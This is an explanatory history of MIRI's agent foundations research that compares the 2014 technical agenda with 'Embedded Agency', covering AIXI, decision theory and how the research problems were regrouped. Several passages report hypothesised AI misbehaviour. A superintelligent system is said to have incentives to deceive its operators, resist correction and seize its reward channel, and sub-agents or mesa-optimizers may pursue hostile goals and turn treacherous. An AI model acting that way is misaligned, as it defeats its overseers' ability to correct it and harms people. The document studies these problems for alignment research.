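# From MIRI's 2014 Technical Agenda to Embedded Agency: What Was Kept, Merged, Dropped and Added

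## Background: the idealized agent and the papers of 2013 to 2020

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies, in mathematical terms, what it means for a system to learn about a world and act in it towards a goal. It developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In December 2014, MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (the 2014 agenda), a set of open problems for the field. The problems concern how to build a system that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, how to keep it open to correction, and how to give it the right goals.

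Four years later Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, covered much of the same ground in *Embedded Agency* (2019), first posted online in October and November 2018 (the 2018 restatement). They presented the problems as parts of one question: how can an agent reason and act when it is part of the world it reasons about? Many of their problems are recognisably those of 2014, some under new names, while others appear in only one of the two texts. A first reading does not make clear whether the research changed or only its presentation. Both pairs of researchers started from the same idealized agent and made mostly the same objections to it.

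### MIRI and "alignment" in 2014

MIRI's stated aim in its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world". In 2013, the year before its technical agenda, MIRI cut back its public outreach and turned to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that would be good for humanity, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) partly explained the change by saying that the quickest route to general AI was probably a large patchwork of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which nobody who had safety in mind from the beginning would build. Technical research remained MIRI's priority for about a decade, but in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute expected to rank policy and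 communications above it.

Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They did not think that good behaviour in tests could establish this, and argued that engineers would also need a theory that justified their confidence. They compared the problem to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal player could search the whole tree of possible moves. No machine can carry out that search, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence, which is why so much of this literature is about an agent that nobody could ever build.

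### Solomonoff induction

The nearest thing to such a description began with the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 formalized the problem of learning from data with no prior knowledge of their source. A predictor receives one bit, a 0 or a 1, at each turn and predicts the bits that follow. Every computer program that prints a string of bits counts as a possible explanation of the data. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simpler explanations start with more weight. The predictor then discards every program whose output disagrees with what it has seen. The probability it gives to a possible next bit is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict that bit.

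A toy version with three programs shows the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2 bits | 1/4 = 8/32 | 000000… |
| Alternating | 3 bits | 1/8 = 4/32 | 010101… |
| One blip | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010000… |

Suppose the first bit is 0. All three programs fit, with a total weight of 13/32. "Zeros" predicts another 0 and the other two predict a 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/13, or about 62%. The second bit is 1, which eliminates "Zeros". The remaining two programs both predict that the third bit will be 0, and it is. For the fourth bit, "Alternating" predicts 1 with a weight of 4/32 and "One blip" predicts 0 with a weight of 1/32, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 80%.

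In the full theory, the list contains every program. No computer can carry out the calculation, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever print another bit. But the theory does guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. "Alternating" started with 4/13 of the weight, so if it is the true source of the data, the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to the actual bits can never fall below 4/13. (In the example, 5/13 for the second bit times 4/5 for the fourth is 4/13.) This limits the predictor's total surprise, so its forecasts must eventually become good. The guarantee depends on the true program being on the list, an assumption known as realizability. Demski, in a passage that MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reprinted, observed that a Bayesian reasoner generally relies on this assumption for convergence.

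### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the problem to an agent that also acts. At each step the agent sends out an action *a*, and the environment sends back an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. AIXI is Hutter's solution, the agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing an action at step *k*:

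$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program representing a candidate environment. For a given complete history of actions, observations and rewards, from step 1 to a final step *m*, the last sum adds up the weights 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> of all the programs that would produce exactly those observations and rewards when given those actions. This is Solomonoff's weighting again, with actions as an extra input.

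The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step to the last, which the formula multiplies by the weight of each possible history. Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket. Each sum averages over everything the environment might send back at a given step, and each maximum picks the best action at a given step, assuming AIXI will also choose well later. Working back from step *m* to step *k* gives a score for each action available now, and "arg max" returns the action with the highest score. The weights need not add up to one, since dividing all the scores by the same number would not change which action scores highest.

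Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its record. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. The second is 5 bits long and gives nothing for left and 3 for right. AIXI weights a program of length n by 2^-n, so left scores 1 × 1/8, or 4/32, and right scores 3 × 1/32, or 3/32. AIXI goes left, although right offers the larger reward, because the program that rewards right is more complex. If the reward for right were 5, AIXI would go right. With more steps left, it might also try an action just to learn which program is true, since later rewards count toward the score.

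### Dualistic and embedded agents

AIXI stands outside its environment. In its formula, the expression *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>*m*</sub>) feeds actions into the environment program *q* from outside, and no program *q* computes what AIXI will do. The question "what would happen if I went right?" therefore always has an answer, even when AIXI is certain to go left, because one can feed "right" into the program and read off the output. Nothing in the environment can alter the machinery that chooses the actions.

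AIXI is also larger than anything it models. To evaluate the last sum, it has to run every computable world in full detail. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these worlds can contain it as a working part. Demski and Garrabrant write that the agent is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

"Embedded Agency" calls such agents dualistic. They are also often called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. The paper's example is Alexei, who is playing a video game and interacts with it only through the screen and controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is playing real life. Her choice is part of the world she is trying to predict, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones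 she does not take. She is smaller than her world and cannot store even one accurate hypothesis about the whole of it. She can modify herself, for better or worse, and she is made of parts that might work against her.

Emmy is an embedded agent, which Demski and Garrabrant define as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. These four complications inspired their division of the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, though they warn that the complications are entangled. They use AIXI partly as a contrast and partly as a model of success. They feel they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

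Little of this contrast was new in 2018. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein already described a smarter-than-human agent as "embedded within and computed by" a complex universe. They pointed out that Solomonoff's theory assumes a separation between agent and environment, as does Hutter's extension of it to actions, and they asked what would replace Solomonoff's theory without that assumption. (They also objected that an AIXI-like agent, which maximizes the reward it observes, has good reason to seize control of the channel through which the reward arrives. This problem would apply even to Alexei.) Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already used the word "embedded" in "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012), which Fallenstein and Soares built on in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). They judged that treating agents as part of their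 environment fits the real world better than the traditional framework does, then showed that an agent which regards its own future versions in this way can run into paradoxes of self-reference. The word's appearance in the 2018 title is therefore no evidence of a new idea, though how much of the research programme depended on the idea could have changed.

### The papers in order

The sequence starts in 2013 with a long draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling" agents, which approve building successors with the same goals and a very similar design. The online announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), traces the work through MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The draft's full title also mentions the "Löbian obstacle", a problem from mathematical logic that stops such an agent from trusting reasoning as strong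 as its own. In December 2013 Rob Bensinger began a series of posts on the discussion site Less Wrong about naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. The first post covered bridge hypotheses, the rules that connect a learner's experiences with physical events in its model of the world.

The agenda followed in December 2014. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, listed six supporting papers, on corrigibility (a system's readiness to let its makers correct it), decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself), realistic world-models and value learning. MIRI's web page for the whole packet, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists all six under the year 2015 and includes an annotated bibliography of research up to January 2015.

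In a note added to its announcement on 15 July 2016, MIRI wrote that the overview would appear in a Springer anthology under the title "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". The title was meant to distinguish it from a second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems, that MIRI would pursue in parallel. In September 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published "Logical Induction", which presents a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The Springer chapter came out in 2017, as planned.

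By December of that year, Garrabrant had sorted MIRI's recent work in agent foundations into four categories. The *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* lists them as decision theory, naturalized world-models, subagent avoidance and robust delegation. MIRI published a fuller plan, *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), in March, and its *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) pointed readers to it. MIRI released the first instalment of "Embedded Agency" on 29 October 2018, to coincide with the launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion (MIRI 2018). GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative front end to Less Wrong, dates the full text to 15 November. Demski and Garrabrant put a lightly rewritten version on arXiv, the preprint server, in February 2019, and expanded all the versions in August 2020.

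### Which version is which

Both texts exist in more than one version, and the differences affect any comparison between them. The agenda's wording changed even under its first title. In the extract in MIRI's announcement, a solid theoretical understanding is "necessary" for confidence in a system, while in copies of the report it is "important". Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made larger changes in the retitled version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They renamed "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification", moved their reasons for choosing the agenda's problems from the closing discussion to the introduction, and removed a subsection headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" They added a footnote conceding that "aligned" might better refer to the interests of all sentient beings. They also softened the claim that in safety-critical applications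 it is crucial "that the theory come first", so that only "certain theoretical insights" had to. The formal statement of naturalized induction is word for word the same in both versions of the agenda.

"Embedded Agency" is the harder case, because the copies now in circulation differ from the 2018 text. An update in August 2020, which MIRI's *Embedded Agency* web page describes as substantial, changed the illustrated version, the plain text and the arXiv paper. An accompanying note, *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* (2020), lists the main changes. In it, Demski says that the old version often "gestured at an idea" without properly explaining it. Two topics grew from a few sentences each to full sections: Newcomblike problems, in which the world contains copies or predictions of the agent, and ε-exploration, in which an agent occasionally acts at random. The update also added new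 material, including a section on treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. It replaced the terms "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers" with "mesa-optimizers", a term from a 2019 paper.

Some of these changes could mislead a reader who wants to know the purpose of the 2018 restatement. The current section on robust delegation opens with an explicit account of the AI alignment problem and includes a remark that much of the work in that area is motivated by the goal of aligning AI systems with what humans want. Demski added both in 2020. Anyone making a claim about the 2018 text therefore needs to consult either the first arXiv version, from February 2019, or the note's list of changes. According to that list, only the term for inner optimizers changed in the introduction, so the passages on Alexei, Emmy and AIXI appear to be original.

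Garrabrant's plan of March 2018 originally used the phrase "naturalized world-models". MIRI changed this to "embedded world-models" on 23 November 2018, when it edited the page to match "Embedded Agency".

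## How the two documents are organized

Soares and Fallenstein grouped their problems by what the makers of an AI system would need to get right. Demski and Garrabrant grouped theirs by the ways in which an embedded agent differs from a dualistic one. Many of the same problems appear in both documents, but they are often grouped with different problems. MIRI's March 2018 plan, published between the two documents, already has most of the later grouping.

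### The 2014 agenda: three questions and six topics

Soares and Fallenstein opened with a reason to expect trouble from a superintelligent system, meaning one smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default such a system would have an incentive to acquire resources that people are using. That would also give it an incentive to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it. These incentives would not depend on a lust for power or any other human drive.

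This led them to the agenda's three questions, each with its own heading: how to make an agent pursue its goals reliably, how to specify good goals, and how to keep the agent open to correction, since its first version is bound to contain mistakes. Under "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", Soares and Fallenstein discussed how to build an agent that reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined. Programmers could align such an agent with some goal, though not necessarily a good one. Under "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs", they discussed how to keep an agent from having incentives to deceive and resist its programmers, so that the programmers can still repair it after it has become very capable.

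"The Value Learning Problem" is about the goals themselves. Its example is a system designed to cure cancer that steals resources, builds robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its makers may have meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that goal relies on a great deal of unstated human knowledge. Making the system smart enough to work out what they meant would not be enough, because it could understand their intent without acting on it, just as people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction but still use contraceptives.

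Reliable agent design takes up most of the 2014 agenda, with about six pages against about two for error tolerance and value learning together. It is the only one of the three with subsections, which cover realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. These four subjects, together with error tolerance and value learning, make up the agenda's six topics. Soares and Fallenstein explained that reliable agent design raised the most questions that researchers could already work on. They did not rank it above the other two challenges, and they called a solution to value learning vital.

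Within these topics, Soares and Fallenstein gave each of fifteen problems a label and a short statement. They called fourteen of the problems technical and the other, normative uncertainty, philosophical.

| Heading and topic | Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable designs:** world-models | Naturalized induction | What is the learning problem for an agent that its own environment contains and computes? |
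| | Ontology identification | How can an agent find the things its goals mention in its model of the world? |
| **Reliable designs:** decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always identifies the best available action? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | What else would be different if a fixed program made a different choice? |
| **Reliable designs:** logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic? |
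| | Logical priors | What probabilities should such a reasoner start with? |
| **Reliable designs:** Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about a smarter one without working out its every action? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons as it does, without paradox? |
| **Error tolerance** | Corrigibility | What kind of reasoning allows for the agent's own dangerous flaws? |
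| | Utility indifference | Can an agent change goals on demand without wanting to cause or prevent the change? |
| | Domesticity | What would safely motivate an agent to have a low impact? |
| **Value learning** | Multi-level world-models | How can an agent build models at several levels of description from its sense data? |
| | Ambiguity identification | Which aspects of value do the training data leave open? |
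| | Operator modeling | How can an agent work out its operators' preferences from a model of them? |
| | Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? |

Several of these problems depend on others. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers would need a theory of logical uncertainty to state naturalized induction formally and to develop a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. The headings group the problems by purpose, and some dependencies cross them. Multi-level world-models are listed under value learning, but stating the problem fully requires models that suit ontology identification, which is listed under reliable design. Operator modeling, also under value learning, calls for a model of the operator as "a subsystem embedded within the larger world".

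### The chess analogy

Much of the agenda explains why people worried about dangerous AI should work on such abstract questions. Soares and Fallenstein began with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligent system could find far stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein did not trust testing alone.

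MIRI's 2014 technical agenda calls for a formal understanding of both the problem a system is meant to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. Explaining why a system works would have to wait until someone had designed it, but researchers could start stating the problem precisely straight away.

To show what such a statement contributes, they went back to an essay that Edgar Allan Poe wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if one's own move did, the opponent's reply would not. Poe concluded that no mere mechanism could play chess. (He was right to suspect a person inside the Turk.)

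Shannon's game tree removes the difficulty because it branches at each position into all the legal moves, including the opponent's. An ideal player can start from the finished games, mark each as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards. A position is a win for the player whose turn it is if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. In principle, a machine could follow these steps to work out a good move from the position.

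Soares and Fallenstein cited the "universal measure of intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 as a preliminary example of such a description for general intelligence. The measure builds on AIXI and scores an agent on how well it learns about an external environment and collects reward there. Soares and Fallenstein called it the type of formalization they were looking for, but objected that it makes simplifying assumptions, including that the agent is separate from its environment.

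The analogy is imperfect because Shannon already had the rules of chess and a definition of checkmate, while Soares and Fallenstein had no agreed equivalent of either for an agent in the real world. Several of the fifteen problems therefore require definitions before methods. In naturalized induction, for instance, the first step is to define the learning problem, including how to score an agent that attempts it.

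### Four tests for including a problem

Soares and Fallenstein required each of the 2014 agenda's fifteen problems to be tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to machines.

Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if it was concrete enough for researchers to make progress on it immediately. They thought most of the work of aligning a real smarter-than-human system could not begin until someone had a working design for one. In the first version of the agenda, they wrote that they had therefore concentrated on the problems faced by "an intelligent system embedded within reality". In the retitled version, they changed this phrase to "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". The original wording is weak evidence that embedding influenced their choice of problems in 2014, although they did not make it a criterion.

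In the 2014 agenda, MIRI called a problem uncrowded if few people were studying it and ordinary AI research might not solve it. Program verification uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves correctly. MIRI considered it crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.

A problem counted as focused if solving it would help people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. MIRI feared that developers might learn to build very capable systems well before they learned to make them safe.

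The remaining test was whether people could leave the work to AI systems. A capable system would have reason to improve its vision or its command of language, since both would help it deal with the world. But people couldn't leave corrigibility to the system, because if it had an incentive to deceive its programmers, nobody could rely on it to remove that incentive.

Soares and Fallenstein considered the objection to this test that people could build a system that makes good enough decisions, restrict it to areas where they trust those decisions, and have it develop a better decision theory. They replied that nobody yet knew enough to be confident in this indirect approach either. People also need to understand a task before they can delegate it safely. For example, someone who understands Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change beliefs, can ask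 a machine for better approximations to it. Without that understanding, they could only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and would have trouble judging the answer.

The problems do not pass all the tests equally well. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein judged that there were certainly not many people working on them and that near-term progress seemed possible, though it was less clear that anyone could solve them completely. The claim that the problems were focused was the hardest to defend, because some readers thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that progress there might make it easier to design any intelligent system. They argued that it would help more with aligned systems, because developers might build a powerful system from methods they did not properly understand but probably could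 not align it.

### Alexei, Emmy and the four complications

All four tests concern whether a problem is worth working on, so the problems that pass them need not have much in common. In *Embedded Agents*, the first instalment of the restatement, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) looked for a common source for the problems. They began with someone who wants to build a robot to achieve a real-world goal. To succeed, the robot must learn many things that its builder does not know. Building it is a hard engineering problem, but they were interested in the more basic question of what it means to build a learning agent like that.

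"Embedded Agency" approaches the question through Alexei and Emmy. Alexei may be unsure which video game he is playing, but he knows exactly how each possible game would respond to any sequence of button presses, so he is uncertain only about facts, not about what follows from them. He may try something just to rule out some possible games, but he never has to improve the way he thinks. He can treat himself as an atom, with no parts that might change or go wrong. Emmy has none of these advantages, and the four complications in her position correspond, in order, to the four subproblems.

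Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, which leads to decision theory. Alexei can treat his game as a function, a rule that assigns a result to every possible input. If one button scores 3 points and another scores 5, the operation "arg max" compares the two results and returns the second button. Emmy has no function of this sort to work with, because she "is the universe poking itself", as Demski and Garrabrant put it. They listed three open problems in this area:

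- logical counterfactuals, or how to reason about an action that one can prove one will not take;
- worlds that contain copies of the agent or trustworthy predictions of what it will do;
- logical updatelessness, which would extend "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have committed to beforehand, to agents with logical uncertainty.

Emmy is also smaller than her world, which creates the problem of embedded world-models. Her hypotheses cannot include the true world, so she will have to revise her beliefs in ways that standard Bayesian theory does not cover. She also has to model the world from inside it. The open problems listed here are logical uncertainty, multi-level modeling and ontological crises. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, is framed in terms of things that do not match the real world.

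Robust delegation arises because Emmy can reason about and improve herself. She wants to become more capable without changing her goals for the worse. Demski and Garrabrant treated this as a special principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to act on its behalf. In one sense the initial agent has all the power, because it decides what successor to make, but in another the successor does, because it is much more intelligent. The same difficulty arises whether the agent learns over time, rewrites itself or builds a powerful tool. They listed Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility as the major open problems.

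Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, which raises the problem of subsystem alignment. An agent that wants to save the world might spend much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it creates a sub-agent that cares only about money, the sub-agent might suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world to make even more. The agent could also create such a sub-agent by accident, because when it searches a rich enough set of possible solutions, it may select one that pursues a goal, and that goal may differ from the agent's. One big open problem, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is how to build an optimizer (a system that searches for whatever scores best by some measure) without producing others that work against it.

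The four complications are entangled, so Demski and Garrabrant did not want readers to treat them as separate categories. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. If her world is sufficiently larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, and then she no longer has clear input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant said the subproblems are entangled too, and described them as aspects of a single concept.

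The chapters of the full text also lead into one another. Demski and Garrabrant ended the decision theory chapter by noting that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so the discussion turns to world-models. That chapter ends with the observation that non-Bayesian agents tend to conflict with their future selves, which leads to robust delegation, since that topic includes an agent's trust in its future self. The delegation chapter ends with a proposal to amplify a small agent by simulating it many times, so that the copies can divide a large problem among themselves. Some of those computations might turn out to be harmful, which leads to subsystem alignment. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein noted links between particular problems but did not present their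 six topics as one continuous argument.

### The halfway form: the plan of March 2018

According to MIRI's March 2018 plan, Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of predicting how much progress the institute would make in each research area that year. He divided MIRI's alignment research into five categories. Four became the subproblems of the restatement, although embedded world-models were then called "naturalized world-models". The fifth, "other", was mainly for any progress on MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda that had little connection with agent foundations.

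The plan briefly describes each category and lists a few central problems, which differ slightly from the open problems in the restatement's introduction. The plan lists naturalized induction under world-models, but the introduction omits it. Garrabrant included coordination, extortion and reflective stability under decision theory. He put informed oversight, the problem of how an overseer can know enough about a system's work to judge it, under robust delegation. The only problem he named under subsystem alignment was benign induction, which concerns learning methods that do not produce harmful subprocesses.

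The plan does not derive these categories from Emmy's four complications, so MIRI was using nearly the same division for planning several months before Demski and Garrabrant published the argument for it. The dates do not show whether they thought of the division or the argument first.

MIRI placed the old categories of logical uncertainty and naturalized induction under world-models, and most of its then-current problems in Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning under robust delegation. Subsystem alignment and "other" were new categories.

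The regrouping affected how MIRI's record looked. MIRI scored its progress in each area under both schemes, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Each cell below shows the prediction for a year, followed by MIRI's later assessment.

| Year | Vingean reflection | Error tolerance | Value specification | Robust delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
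| 2016 | 1, then 4 | 3, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 3, then 4 |
| 2017 | 1, then 4 | 1, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 4 |

MIRI pointed out that the combined category, "robust delegation", makes the 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were. It had expected significant progress on error tolerance and value learning and little on Vingean reflection. The opposite happened, but these errors nearly cancel out when the three topics are combined. In all three years the combined score matches the highest of the three separate scores, which fits MIRI's stated practice of rating a year by its most important results. Error tolerance and value specification never scored above 2, so the progress MIRI recorded for robust delegation was mostly progress on Vingean reflection.

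### The two lists side by side

Demski and Garrabrant named ten open problems in their introduction, compared with the fifteen labelled problems in the 2014 agenda. The chapters of the enlarged text open with longer lists, with 24 entries in total. The table groups all three sets of problems by the 2018 subproblems. Its last column leaves out entries that repeat an open problem from the introduction, sometimes under another name.

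| 2018 subproblem | Related problems from 2014 | Open problems in the 2018 introduction | Further entries in the enlarged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals; logical counterfactuals | Logical counterfactuals; copies or predictions of the agent; logical updatelessness | Counterfactuals in general; reasoning about other agents; extortion; coordination |
| Embedded world-models | Naturalized induction; ontology identification; impossible possibilities; logical priors; multi-level world-models | Logical uncertainty; multi-level modeling; ontological crises | Realizability; high-level models; naturalized induction; anthropic reasoning |
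| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection; Löbian obstacle; corrigibility | Vingean reflection; value learning; corrigibility | Tiling; Goodhart's law; informed oversight |
| Subsystem alignment | None | Optimizers that do not produce hostile optimizers | Benign induction; benign optimization; transparency; mesa-optimizers |
| No separate entry | Utility indifference; domesticity; ambiguity identification; operator modeling; normative uncertainty | | |

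The added entries include anthropic reasoning, Goodhart's law and mesa-optimizers. Anthropic reasoning deals with questions such as how to reason when several copies of oneself may exist. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what one cares about once people or machines start to optimize for it. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, whether or not anyone intended it.

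The problems' names are only a rough guide to their content, even though Demski and Garrabrant described their research directions as "largely a refactoring" of the earlier problems. The Löbian obstacle has no entry of its own in 2018, but Demski and Garrabrant mentioned it when describing Vingean reflection. Ambiguity identification and operator modeling were parts of value learning in 2014, which appears in the restatement as a single problem. Copies of the agent have no label in the 2014 agenda, but Soares and Fallenstein used an agent playing a game against a perfect copy of itself to explain why counterfactuals are difficult, and they pointed to updateless decision theory as a promising approach. Multi-level world-models kept almost the same name but moved from value learning to world-models.

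## Three views of what changed

Demski and Garrabrant wrote that they had mostly reorganized the problems in the 2014 agenda. Soares, who co-wrote that agenda, presented embedded agency as something MIRI had been studying since then. The documents also support the bolder reading that the research itself changed.

### Repackaging

In the conclusion of "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant called their research directions "largely a refactoring" of the agenda's problems, using a programmers' term for reorganizing code without changing what it does. They thought the main difference was the framing. They summarized the old one as "Here are various things it would be valuable to understand about aligning AI systems". Theirs presented "a central mystery about how the universe works", along with smaller mysteries that offer ways of approaching it.

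Garrabrant gave a similar account in a comment under the first instalment of "Embedded Agency". A reader had asked how much of the AI safety problem embedded agency represents. Garrabrant did not give a figure, but replied that it was "mostly all the same problems" as before. He said the new version presented them as having a single goal, based on curiosity, while the old one had made them look independent. He and Demski both attributed the overlap to researchers having drawn up each list by looking for what confused them most about agents in the real world.

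MIRI described the change in much the same way. It wrote in *2017 in review* (2018) that Garrabrant had "refactored" the agenda into four categories that year, and in *2018 in review* (2019) that "Embedded Agency" reframes the agenda as "different angles of attack on a single central difficulty". It listed the text as a new introduction to its research directions, next to a set of exercises for newcomers, and not among the year's results in any one area. Some readers commented online that "Embedded Agency" was the first thing that made them feel they understood MIRI's research. One would expect such comments if the presentation had improved, but they are little evidence of whether the content changed as well.

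The explanation from a common origin is plausible but incomplete. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein set four tests for including a problem, and being confusing was not one of them. The tests may have narrowed down a list already drawn up out of curiosity. MIRI's November 2018 research update (Soares 2018) gives this some support, since it describes the institute's goal "for many years" as resolving fundamental confusions about alignment and intelligence. But people who use the same method twice, four years apart, can still find different things to be confused about, and the words "largely" and "mostly" allow for this.

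### An older theme made explicit

In his update, Soares describes a better understanding of embedded agency as "one of our main research priorities" since the 2014 agenda, and he defines the subject by the same four complications that set Emmy apart from Alexei. This gives a different impression from Garrabrant's comment, which could suggest that the problems had no common subject until he and Demski gave them one.

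As a co-author of the agenda, Soares was well placed to know what its problems had in common. But he was writing with hindsight, in the month MIRI finished publishing "Embedded Agency", and he referred to the 2014 document by the title MIRI chose for it in 2016. Other staff wrote parts of the update, although Soares endorsed all of it. The update is therefore better evidence of how MIRI understood its past work in 2018 than of how it planned that work in 2014.

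A more detailed version of this view comes from Rob Bensinger, who wrote the early posts on naturalized induction. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes his 2021 statement that researchers working on the problems of reliable agent design are all trying to extend formal models of agents to an agent that is embedded in its environment and must reason about itself the same way it reasons about other physical systems. They do this by removing simplifying assumptions from the models. One is that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and without it the agent faces logical uncertainty. Another is that the agent and its environment affect each other only through simple, fixed channels, and removing it leads to naturalized induction and to much of the trouble with counterfactuals.

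The 2014 agenda supports Bensinger's account on several topics. Soares and Fallenstein defined naturalized induction as the learning problem of an embedded agent. On decision theory, they asked how to identify the best action given a description of an environment and an agent embedded in it. They added in a footnote that the procedure should work even where no clear line separates agent from environment. On logical uncertainty, they wrote that reasoning about an environment that contains the agent as a subprocess is "inherently" a problem of logical uncertainty.

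The theme is much less prominent in the rest of the agenda. The word "embedded" does not appear in the discussions of Vingean reflection and error tolerance, and under value learning it appears only in the problem of operator modeling. The idea sometimes appears without the word, as when Soares and Fallenstein, discussing domesticity, asked how to tell an agent that it can't affect the physical world when its own memory is physical. But their main reason for working on error tolerance was that a capable system would have incentives to resist correction, and they did not trace those incentives to the system being part of its environment. In 2014, embedding clearly connected about half of the six topics. Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant used it to introduce every subproblem, which goes beyond making an old theme explicit.

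MIRI's use of the word "naturalized" widened in a similar way. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein used it only when discussing induction. By December 2017, MIRI was using it for the whole subject, writing in a fundraising post that its recent work had focused on decision theory and "other questions related to naturalized agency" (MIRI 2017). Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, gives "naturalized agency" as the old term for embedded agency.

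The fundraising post also contains an early form of the argument that Demski and Garrabrant later published. MIRI attributed three of Garrabrant's four categories to the lack of a sharp boundary between agent and environment. Traditional models of decision-making and world-modeling assume such a boundary. The category that became subsystem alignment arises because an AI system may consist of many processes with different goals, which makes it unclear where one agent ends and another begins.

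Robust delegation was the exception. MIRI introduced it without mentioning embedding, as the problem of ensuring that one can trust an AI system or a successor with a task. Demski and Garrabrant connected it to embedding a year later, through Emmy's ability to improve herself. This step brought value learning and corrigibility under the theme of embedding, and it has the least support in the earlier texts.

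### A change of substance

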